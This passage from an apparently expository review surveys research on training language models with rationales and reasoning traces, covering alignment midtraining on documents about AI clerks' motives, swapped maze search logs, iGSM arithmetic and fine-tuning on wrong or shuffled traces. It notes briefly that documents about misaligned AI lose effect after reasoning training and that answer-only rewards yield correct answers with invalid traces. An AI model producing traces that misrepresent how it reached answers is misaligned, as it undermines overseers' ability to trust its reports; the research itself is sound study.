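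In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), every training response was both in Spanish and in capital letters, and ordinary fine-tuning taught the language model both habits. When the researchers put an instruction that elicits Spanish before each training example, the model learned to write in capitals but largely did not pick up the Spanish. The instruction gave no reasons, but it separated two features that always occurred together. This is the opposite of what happened with the sentences in the rooms, since the model failed to learn the feature that the text named. One plausible explanation is that the instruction already made the model write in Spanish, so training did little to change its default language.

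### Language models and ambiguous examples

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to the confounded rooms, but uses far larger models. Its experiment is set in a fictional port where AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. A clerk might follow a charter, which ranks qualified crews by rules such as fewest voyages this year, or might pick the cheapest crew. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks with one of these motives. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which both motives led to the same crew.

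When the motives later conflicted, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model trained on profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. As in the rooms experiment, the text determined which motive the model followed when the examples were consistent with both. However, many of the documents included examples of clerks making particular decisions as well as explanations. When Baines and colleagues replaced the worked cases for two of the charter's rules with general descriptions, the documents were less effective at making the model follow those rules.

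Unlike the experiments in the rooms, they also tried replacing 164 of the 8,192 decisions, or 2%, with decisions that went against the documents. The charter model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew only 46% of the time. Yet in conversation, the charter model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. Text could decide between two concepts when the examples fit both equally well, but a few contrary examples outweighed it. Real training data seldom fit two concepts equally well, which limits how far the result from the rooms can be extended.

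The method of fine-tuning also mattered. In a smaller model, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points when followed by SFT on ambiguous decisions, but by only 8 points when followed instead by RL without written reasoning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* similarly reports that the effects of documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after the model was trained for reasoning. In both cases the models were trained on the documents first, whereas Lampinen's agents learned their sentences and actions together, which may have tied the two more closely.

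Baines and colleagues also repeated an earlier experiment on six smaller models, with documents that linked a liking for cream cheese either to affordability or to America. Some models then trained on examples that favoured cream cheese. The question was whether the documents changed what the models learned from those examples, or merely made them keener on affordability or America in general. If T is the strength of the wider attitude, the relevant quantity is

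T(documents and examples) − T(examples only) − T(documents only) + T(neither).

The measure is zero if the documents have the same effect with or without the examples. Of twelve results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. The model with the largest effect for affordability showed none for America, and the model with the largest effect for America showed none for affordability. Most of these experiments used a single training run per condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

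## Training from scratch on reasoning steps that can be checked

A model like GLM-4.5-Air has been trained on a large part of the internet before an experiment begins, so if it does well after training on rationales, it may already have learned the concept or even been trained on similar test questions. Its reasoning traces are also in ordinary English, which no program can reliably check. Some researchers avoid both problems by training small networks from random initial values on artificial problems where a program can check every step. But these networks learn only a narrow task, such as solving mazes or doing an unusual kind of arithmetic.

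### Search logs for mazes

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained networks to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. The traces were logs of A*, a standard search algorithm, which works as follows:

1. A* keeps an open list of cells that it has discovered but not yet explored. For each cell it records g, the number of steps from the start, and h, an estimate of the steps left to the goal. Here h is the horizontal plus the vertical distance, ignoring walls.
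2. It takes the cell with the lowest g + h off the open list and puts it on a closed list.
3. It adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list and goes back to step 2, until it closes the goal.

Each operation adds an entry to the log. For example, "create 3 4 c2 c5" means that the search discovered the cell at position (3, 4), two steps from the start and an estimated five from the goal. Each training example consisted of the maze, the log and the path.

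A validator program checks a network's trace by replaying it, and every operation must be correct. The trace fails if it enters a wall, closes a cell that is not on the open list, never reaches the goal or leads to a different path from the one in the answer. The path in the answer is checked separately, by an easier test. It must go from start to goal through free neighbouring cells, but it need not be the shortest.

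The networks had about 380 million parameters, and each trained on 500,000 mazes. Some trained on Wilson mazes, which have no loops, so only one route connects any two cells. Others trained on grids with randomly placed walls. Networks trained on correct logs were tested on new mazes of the same type. The Wilson network solved 79.9% of its mazes, and 97.7% of those solutions came with a valid log. The random-wall network solved 56.2%, and 81.1% of those solutions came with a valid log, so almost a fifth of its correct paths came with a faulty one.

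In a smaller experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues tested whether a network had learned the A* algorithm. They trained it on 50,000 Wilson mazes with logs of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. It solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range but only 16.2% of mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, and just over half of those solutions had valid traces. Longer logs give more chances for error, but if the error rate per token had stayed constant, the network would still have solved a little under half of the longer mazes. Its imitation of A* was therefore clearly worse outside the range of log lengths it was trained on.

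### Logs from the wrong maze

Valmeekam and colleagues then shuffled the logs among the training examples, so that each maze kept its correct path but came with another maze's log. A network trained on these swapped traces learns what an A* log looks like, but the logs are unrelated to the mazes it is solving. The table also includes results for caves, which none of the networks trained on. Caves are open chambers and corridors that a random walk carves out of solid wall.

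| Training mazes | Traces in training | Wilson mazes solved | Random-wall mazes solved | Caves solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3% | 0.2% | 11.7% |
| Random-wall | Correct | 40.8% | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Random-wall | Swapped | 45.8% | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The networks trained on swapped logs never wrote a valid trace, yet they did at least as well as the others in every column. The result held when the researchers retrained the random-wall networks from different starting values, with the swapped version scoring 87.8% on caves and the correct version 66.3%.

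The most dramatic comparison, 95.4% against 62.1%, is hard to interpret because the table has no answer-only network for random-wall mazes. Without one, it is unclear how much the swapped logs contributed to the 95.4%. Correct logs may also have a practical disadvantage. Across all the test mazes, the networks trained on them wrote malformed traces 31% to 36% of the time, compared with 4% to 10% for the networks trained on swapped logs. Many traces reached the 32,000-token limit without producing a path. The Wilson network trained on correct logs solved only five of 100 grids where the start and goal were in open space. A network that always writes a log for some typical training maze may be less prone to this, because an unfamiliar maze does not affect what it writes. Part of the swapped networks' lead may therefore come from reaching the answer more often.

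Networks trained on a mix of correct and swapped logs did worse than networks trained on either kind alone. With training sets of 50,000 Wilson mazes, networks solved 64.7% when a quarter of the logs were swapped, 61.8% when half were, and 60.0% when three quarters were. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. This may be because the log in a mixed set is sometimes a good guide to the path and sometimes irrelevant, so the network can neither rely on it nor safely ignore it.

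Reinforcement learning widened the gap between right answers and valid traces in one case. As in STaR, the reward depended only on the answer. The random-wall network trained on correct logs improved from 56.2% to 89.1% accuracy on its own type of maze, while the share of its solutions with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The Wilson network trained on correct logs gained about ten points in accuracy and its validity stayed near 98%, so reinforcement learning does not always make traces worse. The Wilson network trained on swapped logs reached 99.5% accuracy but still wrote no valid traces.

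### A school problem with known steps

Research on arithmetic had earlier led to a much more favourable view of traces. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, created iGSM, a generator of word problems loosely modelled on GSM8K, a popular collection of grade-school math questions. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, give a short example. In slightly more natural English than the generator's, it reads:

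- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each manatee has 18 ilea. (An ileum is a part of the gut.)
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.
- How many organs does a salt marsh have?

All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means that only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts. This keeps the numbers small. The solution has five operations:

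1. Ilea per manatee: 18.
2. Manatees per marsh: 3 + 18 = 21.
3. Salivary glands per manatee: 21, the same as the number of manatees.
4. Organs per manatee: 21 + 18 = 39, which leaves 16.
5. Organs per marsh: 21 × 16 = 336, which leaves 14.

The walruses are irrelevant. No sentence gives the number of organs per manatee, so the network has to learn that ilea and salivary glands are both organs. It also has to find a workable order for the steps, because the generator scrambles the sentences.

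The quantities each step requires are known, so a program can check that a trace uses the right ones, defines them before using them, gets the arithmetic right and ends with the quantity in the question. Suppose that in step 4 the network added the number of manatees to the number of ilea, instead of the number of glands. The sum would be the same, because both numbers are 21, but the trace would be invalid.

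Ye and colleagues trained a network of about 124 million parameters on problems with up to 15 operations. They tested it on solution patterns kept out of training, so it could not succeed by recalling a template. It solved 99.1% of new problems with 15 operations and 76.8% of problems with 23, counting only solutions in which every step was valid.

They also found that the network's solutions almost never included an unnecessary step. They took this as a sign of planning, since leaving out a quantity requires working out beforehand that the answer doesn't depend on it. To look for the plan itself, they used probes, which are small classifiers that predict a given piece of information from a network's internal values while leaving the network almost unchanged. After the question but before the first step of the solution, a probe could tell which quantities the answer required with 99.8% accuracy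 on 15-operation problems and 94.7% on 23-operation problems. Probes on a network with random values did much worse, so the information came mostly from training. When the network did write an unnecessary step, the probe had often marked that quantity as necessary beforehand.

Another probe could detect which quantities depended on which, even before the question appeared and for quantities that turned out to be irrelevant. Ye and colleagues said the model had learned a skill that its training data did not require.

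Davis (2024), in *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models*, disputed nearly all of this. He objected that the sentences are close to gibberish and follow a single template, that seven children who have 20 cookies each have a total of two cookies in this arithmetic, and that the harder test problems differ from the training problems only in length. He also denied that the network had learned anything superfluous, since it was trained to predict the next token and knowing the dependencies probably helps with that. A later observation by Puduppully and colleagues supports this argument. In training, the question was always about the one quantity that no other quantity depends on, so a network that tracked the dependencies could have guessed the question in advance.

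Davis's objections to the language of the problems matter less here, because the issue is what traces contribute, not how well models handle school math. He accepted one claim, that the network finds the shortest solutions.

### Right answers with invalid steps

Puduppully and colleagues repeated the experiment and scored answers and traces separately. On problems with 15 operations, only 0.5% of the correct answers had an invalid trace. This share rose to 7.5% with 20 operations and 31.6% with 23, although every trace in training had been valid. About half of the 750 invalid traces behind correct answers to the hardest problems would have passed a check of their form and arithmetic, and failed only when the program compared them with the problem.

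The breakdown of errors suggests that the network reached these answers by luck rather than by some hidden route, at least in the half of the traces that were well formed. In 377 of the 750 traces, a step used the wrong quantity. In 234 of those, the wrong quantity or the result of the step happened to have the right value, as in the example with 21 manatees and 21 glands. In another 119, a later multiplication by zero made the error irrelevant. In these cases, the final answer still followed from the numbers written in the trace.

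The same counts show that the traces were quite informative. On the hardest problems, the network's answer was right 94% of the time when the trace was valid and 32% when it was not. Someone could learn a lot from such a trace by checking it with a program, but would miss many of the errors if they only judged whether it looked sensible.

The 31.6% figure may also be specific to these networks, which were weaker than the originals. Only 39.7% of their solutions to the hardest problems had both a right answer and a valid trace, compared with the 76.8% that Ye and colleagues reported. At that rate, at most about 23% of the original network's correct answers could have had invalid traces.

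### Swapped and shuffled arithmetic

Puduppully and colleagues also trained networks on damaged traces. For swapped traces, they paired each problem with the solution steps of an unrelated problem but kept the correct final answer. For shuffled traces, they randomly reordered all the tokens in the first sentences of a correct solution and left the rest intact. A network that always answers 0 would score about 15%, because 0 is a common answer in this arithmetic.

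| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| First 50% shuffled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| All shuffled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
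| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The networks learned to write jumbled text followed by orderly steps, so none of the traces from the shuffled rows was valid. Shuffling a tenth of the sentences did no harm. When 30% were shuffled, the network still solved three times as many 15-operation problems as a network without traces.

The traces suggest why. The jumble evidently held results that the network used later. In one trace, it contains letters and numbers that no reader could put together, but two later steps use the values 13 and 22 from it, and both are correct. In another, the network takes 5 from the jumble where it needed 19, and the error leads to a wrong answer.

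The swapped traces contained nothing like this. Networks trained on them solved almost every problem with up to four operations, and these problems made up nearly half of the mixed test. They solved 30% of the problems with 11 operations, and with 15 or more they did little better than always answering 0. The network without traces showed a similar decline, with slightly higher accuracy. Both kinds of network could apparently handle a few operations internally, and irrelevant text did not raise that limit.

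### Planning or heading for the usual destination

The training solutions never included unnecessary steps, which partly explains why the model produced the shortest solutions, the one result that Davis accepted. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a network on solutions that worked out every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its solutions to 15-operation problems were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% when the training solutions had none. Two networks trained on the longer solutions still did better on the hardest problems, scoring 67% and 69%, against 58% for the network trained on minimal ones. Perhaps the longer solutions prepared them better for long problems.

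In the manatee problem, the question asks for the organs per marsh, which is also the last step in the chain. A network that always worked towards the end of the chain would therefore look as if it had planned around the question. To separate the two, Puduppully and colleagues kept the text of each problem and asked about a different quantity, as Ye and colleagues had also done. If the question asks for salivary glands per manatee, the solution should stop at step 3. The network sometimes went on to work out the organs anyway, but it almost never worked out the walruses.

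On 20-operation problems, 0.4% of the correct solutions to the original questions included an unnecessary quantity, compared with 3.7% for the new questions. In a version with more irrelevant sentences, the share rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Between 89% and 97% of the unnecessary quantities were steps toward the original answer, although such steps made up only 18% to 28% of the unnecessary quantities the network could have added.

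More than 90% of the correct solutions to the new questions still contained nothing unnecessary, so the network mostly adjusted to the question. Ye and colleagues' probes also remained fairly accurate on questions of this kind, at 93% or more for their medium-length problems. So Puduppully and colleagues seem to go too far when they conclude that the short solutions are a product of how the questions are posed. Their result does show that the network tends towards the usual end point, which means that short solutions to the standard questions are not evidence of planning on their own.

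### Why irrelevant traces helped only in mazes

On familiar problems, swapped traces raised accuracy from 10.0% to 83.3% in Wilson mazes but lowered it from 87.6% to 81.7% in iGSM. They sometimes beat correct traces by a wide margin on unfamiliar mazes, but were no better than guessing on longer arithmetic problems. Three differences between the tasks could explain these contrasting results.

Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the two out-of-distribution tests require different things of a model. An unfamiliar maze has a new layout but the same grid size. A longer iGSM problem requires more operations that each depend on an earlier result, and a network can complete only a limited number of these while computing a single token. Beyond that limit, it has to write down intermediate results, and a trace about another problem contains no results it can use.

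This doesn't explain why irrelevant logs helped so much in familiar mazes. They may have taught the network some basics. A log from the wrong maze still shows how coordinates work, which cells are neighbours and how distances change, all of which a network trained from scratch has to learn. In iGSM, a network trained on the answers alone could already solve most of the shorter problems, so there was less to gain.

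A further experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues fits this account. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model, on 50,000 Wilson mazes. It solved 99.7% of new ones after training on answers alone and 98.0% after training on swapped logs. Swapped logs were also slightly worse than answers alone on two other types of loop-free maze, and much worse on caves (38.1% against 61.5%). Valmeekam and colleagues consider these results largely consistent with their main findings, since the model solved only 1.3% of Wilson mazes before fine-tuning. But compared with answers alone, swapped logs gave almost no benefit to a model that had already learned something about grids. Correct logs did help on one harder type of maze, raising accuracy from 78.2% to 99.3%.

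Extra tokens may also give a network more room to compute, regardless of their content. Puduppully and colleagues cite an experiment in which meaningless filler tokens worked nearly as well as a real trace on a task that splits into parallel parts, but could not replace steps that build on one another. Parts of a maze can be handled in parallel, since a dead end in one corner doesn't depend on what happens in another. A chain of sums and products has fewer parts that can be computed in parallel.

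The existing experiments cannot separate these explanations. Valmeekam and colleagues tested longer mazes only with correct logs, so it would help to test a network trained on swapped logs on them too. If it fails as the iGSM networks did, the limit on internal steps is probably the main factor. Replacing the swapped logs in training with filler of the same length would show whether their content taught the network anything.

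### What a trace is

Kambhampati and colleagues, who include several of the maze researchers, draw the most sceptical conclusion in *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2026). They argue that a user should not read any meaning into a trace. A model that writes "aha" has had no sudden insight that the word reports, and text of this kind may lead people to trust wrong answers. They suggest thinking of a trace as an addition to the prompt. If T is the task and A is the added text, training finds an A for which

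P(the model solves T, given T and A) > P(the model solves T, given T alone).

A does not have to make sense to a person to meet this condition. The swapped mazes fit the idea well, but so would almost any result, because the best A could also be a list of valid steps. The condition can show that a trace is useful, but not why. Kambhampati and colleagues have a stronger case when they advise users to check the answer itself. They do not claim that traces can never be meaningful, only that any meaning may be accidental. The iGSM errors that only a program could catch are a good argument for their advice.

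Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, offer a more specific account of what traces do. Imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard when your memory is wiped every ten seconds, and each time you may add only one word to the board. You would write down whatever you needed to carry on, perhaps in a private shorthand. A language model is in a similar position. If S is the text so far and M(S) is the token that the model computes from it, each step is

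new S = old S followed by M(old S).

Anything else the model computed can affect later tokens only if the model can recompute it from the text. The trace therefore carries the state of the computation from one token to the next.

Such a state need not explain anything. Levy and colleagues use the example of the Catalan numbers, each of which is calculated from all the earlier ones: 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program that writes this list needs the first five numbers to calculate the sixth, but the list does not contain the formula. The program could also add 10 to every number it writes (11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52) and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. It could still use the list to calculate the next number, but the list would mislead anyone who took it literally.

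This account fits the shuffled arithmetic closely, since the network picked up values from a jumble that no person could read. It also explains why swapped traces were useless on long problems. It explains the maze results less well. A network trained on swapped logs could in theory encode information about its maze in the log, but the logs in its training data were unrelated to the mazes, so SFT would have discouraged this.

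Puduppully and colleagues put more weight on content, concluding that the meaning of a trace matters for generalization, even though a useful trace need not be a correct derivation. Three of them, including Kambhampati, also co-wrote the paper against reading meaning into traces, so the disagreement is not simply between separate groups of researchers. In iGSM, networks trained on correct traces scored 58% to 83% on problems longer than any in training, while those trained on swapped traces or no traces stayed near 17%. The networks compared had the same design and worked on the same problems, and a second training run gave similar results for two of the damaged versions, swapped and 30% shuffled. This is good evidence that the correct steps taught the networks a procedure they could extend, though imperfectly.

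This narrow procedure consists of finding the quantities a step needs, combining them and writing down the result. These networks could learn it only from their training traces. A pretrained model may already be able to carry out the procedure, so a faulty rationale could do it less harm, and it might learn less from a correct one.

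## Fine-tuning on wrong, shuffled or rearranged rationales

Researchers can test what rationales contribute to a pretrained model with an ablation. They damage one property of the rationales, such as the order of the words, train a fresh copy of the model on the damaged version and see how much of the gain disappears. If N is the score without rationales, I the score with intact ones and D the score with damaged ones, then

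share of the gain kept = (D − N) / (I − N).

A share near 1 means the gain did not depend on the damaged property, and a negative share means the damaged rationales were worse than no rationales. The comparison is only informative if the intact rationales help and the damage doesn't change their other properties. Published experiments don't always meet both conditions.

### Shuffled words before and after the answer

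Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, ran early ablations on three small language models. They gave a larger model, Mistral-7B, each question with its correct answer and had it write a rationale. On CommonsenseQA, the small model GPT-2 scored 63.1% after training on answers alone, 67.2% with the rationale before the answer and 70.9% with the rationale after it. These three training formats ranked in the same order for all three models on all three sets of questions.

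GPT-2 improved even when it answered first, so the rationales must have changed how it handled the question. But a second experiment suggests that it did not learn to follow an argument. Wadhwa and colleagues shuffled the words of every rationale, and GPT-2 still scored 69.6% when the shuffled text came after the answer, which is 83% of the gain. For example, one question is whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can probably pitch a baseball faster, and its rationale is that bodybuilders tend to be stronger. Shuffling removes the information about who is stronger than whom, but a model that learns to predict the shuffled words may still come to associate pitching and bodybuilders with strength, which is enough to pick the right option.

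A few well-chosen words worked just as well. Wadhwa and colleagues used a standard technique to find the words in each rationale that most influenced the answer, and trained GPT-2 on those words alone. It scored 71.3%, and shuffling the words barely changed the score (71.2%). Words chosen by a measure of similar meaning gave only 63.8%, so the choice of words mattered.

When the shuffled rationale came before the answer, GPT-2 scored 34.6%, far below its score without rationales. The models may have scored poorly because they failed to give an answer. Gemma-2B, another of the small models, scored 20.5% on a set of questions with two options, where guessing would give about 50%. In a related test, models trained on rationales with most of the words masked often kept writing masks until they ran out of space. The drop may therefore be due more to the difficulty of writing jumbled text and then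 stopping than to the loss of coherent reasoning.

Extra computation explains only part of the gain from training on rationales. GPT-2 improved somewhat when Wadhwa and colleagues put meaningless placeholder tokens before the answer, but the benefit levelled off at about 11 tokens and never matched that of real rationales. The words in the real rationales therefore taught the model something, most likely which ideas go with which questions. Knowing these associations may be most of what a model needs for everyday questions, but a math problem in which each step depends on earlier ones should be a harder test.

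### Traces that end in a wrong answer

Developers usually throw away traces that lead to a wrong answer. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared training on these traces with training on traces that lead to a right answer. They had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 math problems, which produced 22,222 traces with right answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. They then trained several Qwen and Llama models on one set or the other. On math tests, training on the wrong-answer traces produced 94.7% of the gain that training on the right-answer traces did.

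The results were similar outside mathematics. On tests of general knowledge, science and coding, the base version of Qwen3-4B averaged 27.4% before training, 37.3% after training on right-answer traces and 38.9% after training on wrong-answer traces. Training on wrong-answer traces also raised its score on the training problems from 13.1% to 34.6%, although every solution it was trained on was wrong.

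*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) found a larger negative effect. Its teacher models were smaller than the students and had learned through RL to write long traces. The scores are averages over four math tests and one science test.

| Student | Teacher | Before training | Wrong-answer traces | Right-answer traces | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
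| 7 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 30.7% | 43.8% | 50.8% | 65% |
| 14 billion | 7 billion | 35.9% | 50.3% | 53.2% | 83% |
| 32 billion | 14 billion | 38.9% | 55.9% | 59.8% | 81% |

The smallest student, fine-tuned only on its teacher's wrong-answer traces, scored 13 points higher than the teacher, which averaged 30.9%. It must have drawn on abilities it already had. The comparison with right-answer traces is less controlled because each question had only one trace, so the two sets contained different questions. The wrong-answer set probably had more hard ones.

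A trace with a wrong answer may be almost entirely right, so neither study shows that models can learn from bad reasoning. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) read ten wrong-answer traces from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and judged that six had only minor problems. They also read ten right-answer traces and judged that four were fundamentally flawed.

One of the flawed traces answers a question about how many ways a student can choose four courses from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin if the four must include English and at least one math course. Three programs include both math courses and six include only one, so the answer is nine. The trace counts the first three programs three times, leaves out the other six and also gets nine. STaR's filter would keep this trace but discard a sound solution with one arithmetic slip.

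### Right answers after wrong steps

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) controlled the steps directly by using a program to write each trace. The questions were about a given text, such as where a man worked while he was also employed at a certain university. Each trace had two steps. One named the type of question (here, two events at the same time), and the other quoted the fact that answers it. For the incorrect traces, the program chose a wrong type and a wrong fact but kept the right answer. The table shows the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly.

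| Model | Questions | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Overlapping events | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Overlapping events | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Overlapping events | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Web searches | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Web searches | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Short stories | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
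| Llama-3.2-1B | Short stories | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that correct traces don't reliably improve answers. The table supports this but gives little evidence about what makes a trace useful. In five of the seven rows, models trained on correct traces scored worse than those trained on answers alone, so these rows can't show how much of a gain remains when the traces are incorrect. Only Qwen3-1.7B on web searches gained much from correct traces, and it gained 74% as much from incorrect ones. It scored 3.4% without traces, which is suspiciously low because the smaller Llama model scored 33.4% after the same training. The traces may have helped it mainly with the form of the answer.

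Training on correct traces also did not ensure correct traces at test time. On the questions about overlapping events, the Qwen model trained on correct traces named the right type only 47% of the time. If it had learned to rely on its trace, these mistakes could have led it to wrong answers. Training on incorrect traces did not reward relying on them, because they never indicated the answer. Training networks from scratch on logs from the wrong maze may not have rewarded relying on the logs either.

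### Damaged numbers and damaged order

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, compared many kinds of damage on a single model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The training set consisted of 4,618 traces with correct answers from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model. These traces were long, with false starts and checks, and each was followed by a tidy written solution. Training on intact traces raised the average score on four math tests from 54.2% to 66.3%. (The paper's table gives 56.7% for the untrained model, but the four scores beside it average 54.2%.)

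Some kinds of damage made little difference. The model scored 63.1% when trained on an equal number of traces with wrong answers, and 63.0% when trained on correct traces stripped of sentences containing phrases such as "wait" or "let me think again". It scored 64.2% with half the digits replaced by random ones and 62.0% with 70% replaced, but only 2.7% with all of them replaced.

Changing the sequence of steps did more harm. The edits below affected only the long trace and left the written solution intact.

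| Edit | A third of steps | Two thirds | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps shuffled | 62.3% | 57.2% | 56.1% |
| Steps deleted | 62.3% | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| Extra steps inserted | 63.7% | 52.0% | 44.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that models learn from the structure of a trace and that the content of individual steps has minimal impact. Their experiment with random digits is weaker evidence for this than it appears. When 70% of the digits are random, the original digit still appears in its place 37% of the time (the 30% left alone, plus a tenth of the rest), while each of the other nine appears only 7% of the time. The right digit is still by far the most common, so training puts little pressure on a model that can already do arithmetic to unlearn it. When every digit is random, the right one is no more common than any other, and the model presumably learns to write numbers at random.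 The experiment shows that a model can learn despite random errors, which is a much weaker claim than that the content doesn't matter.

Shuffling also blurs the distinction between structure and content, because it can put a step before the results it needs. If a trace stores intermediate results for later use, this reordering damages its content too. Training on shuffled traces still produced about 16% of the gain. Some of the differences in these tests are too small to interpret. One of the four tests, the AIME math competition, has only 30 problems, so each problem changes the four-test average by 0.8 points. Three AIME problems account for most of the gap between right-answer and wrong-answer traces.

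The deletions give clearer evidence that the gain does not come from imitating style. A model trained on rationales with two thirds of their steps deleted wrote nine times as much text as the untrained model and used 45 times as many words such as "wait", which are typical of reasoning models, but it scored no better at math.

### What reinforcement learning can repair

The RL that usually follows SFT may undo the damage. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, tested this with OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K. They first looked at the model's own mistakes and sorted them into six types:

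- a slip in the arithmetic
- a number from nowhere
- the wrong operation, such as multiplying when the problem calls for division
- a number from the problem used in the wrong place
- an extra step
- a missing step

Misra and colleagues used a program to insert one type of error into correct solutions and carry its effects through the later steps. They varied the type of error (six types), whether it affected the first or the last equation, and the share of damaged solutions (ten levels, from 10% to 100%). They also varied whether the trace, the answer or both were wrong. These combinations produced 360 training sets, and the undamaged set brought the total to 361.

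The main scores count a problem as solved if either of two attempts is right. After SFT on clean solutions, the model solved 43.6% of the test problems. When every solution was damaged, it solved 13.8% on average, and almost none after training on the worst of the damaged sets. Errors in the first equation did more harm than errors in the last, perhaps because they affected more of the solution. The most harmful combination was a correct trace with a wrong answer. It trained the model to end sound work with a wrong number, and the scores count only the final answer.

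These losses are far larger than those from wrong-answer traces in the other studies. One difference is that a GSM8K solution has only a few steps, so a single error can spoil most of it. The kind of error may also matter. Made-up numbers did harm more slowly than the other types of error, which fits the idea that models can ignore random errors. A consistent mistake, such as swapping multiplication and division, is a pattern that the model can learn.

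Misra and colleagues then applied RL to every model, rewarding correct answers to the original problems. Average accuracy returned to about 60% whatever the share of damaged solutions. The model that began with clean solutions reached 60.7%, and the worst model finished 1.8 points lower. A model's accuracy after SFT hardly predicted its accuracy after RL.

RL without SFT reached only 35.0%, but it reached 69.3% when the model first trained on eight tiny examples of false arithmetic, including one in which 655 + 115 makes 26. The examples probably taught the model the layout, with a trace followed by the answer on a marked line, since they can't have taught it how to solve word problems. The grading program accepted answers only in an exact format, so a model that solved a problem but wrote the answer in the wrong place would have received no reward and learned nothing from it. The model without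 SFT could often find the answer, but not dependably. It solved 80.1% of the problems when at least one of 32 attempts had to be correct, less than ten points behind the other models.

The title's claim that RL "restores reasoning" goes further than the scores, which measure only final answers and don't show whether the steps became valid again. In the maze experiments, RL raised one network's accuracy while its share of valid traces fell by almost half. The scores also come from one small model and one set of fairly easy problems.

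### Familiar style or correct steps

One explanation for the value of imperfect traces is that models learn more easily from text that resembles their own. Chandra and colleagues trained a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters on three kinds of solutions to competition problems from the MATH collection. It reached 17% when trained on correct solutions written by people, 19% on wrong-answer traces from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and 23% on right-answer traces from that larger model. On GSM8K the figures were 29%, 40% and 38%, in the same order. All of these scores are somewhat inflated because each is the best reached at any point in training.

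To test the effect of style, the researchers asked the larger Gemma model to rephrase the human solutions without adding details. With the rephrased solutions, the 2-billion-parameter model's score rose from 17% to 20%, and a 9-billion-parameter version's rose from 30% to 37%. The 9-billion-parameter model also did better than with either kind of model-written trace. This suggests that wording matters even when the mathematics stays the same. But the rephrased text was only slightly more predictable to the student than the original, with a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text) of 3.87 instead of 4.00. The rewriting may also have laid out the steps more clearly.

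Chandra and colleagues then kept the familiar style but removed the correct steps. They had the larger model write completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these in different proportions with traces that reached the right answer.

| Share of completely flawed traces | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

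At the start of training, the student model predicted the flawed traces about as well as the correct ones, and much better than the human solutions. Yet training on the flawed traces led to less than half the score that training on the human solutions did, and to a lower score than the 12% the model achieved before any training. A familiar style is therefore not enough to make traces useful. This result is the strongest evidence that ordinary wrong-answer traces are useful because many of their steps are correct.

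Evidence from larger reasoning models also counts against ease of learning as the main factor. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (Li, Xi and colleagues, 2026) found that traces from DeepSeek-R1 were easier to fit than traces from gpt-oss-120b, with a much lower training loss, but that models trained on the DeepSeek traces generalised worse. Removing DeepSeek traces that often branched off in new directions improved the average score on five tests by 3.6%.

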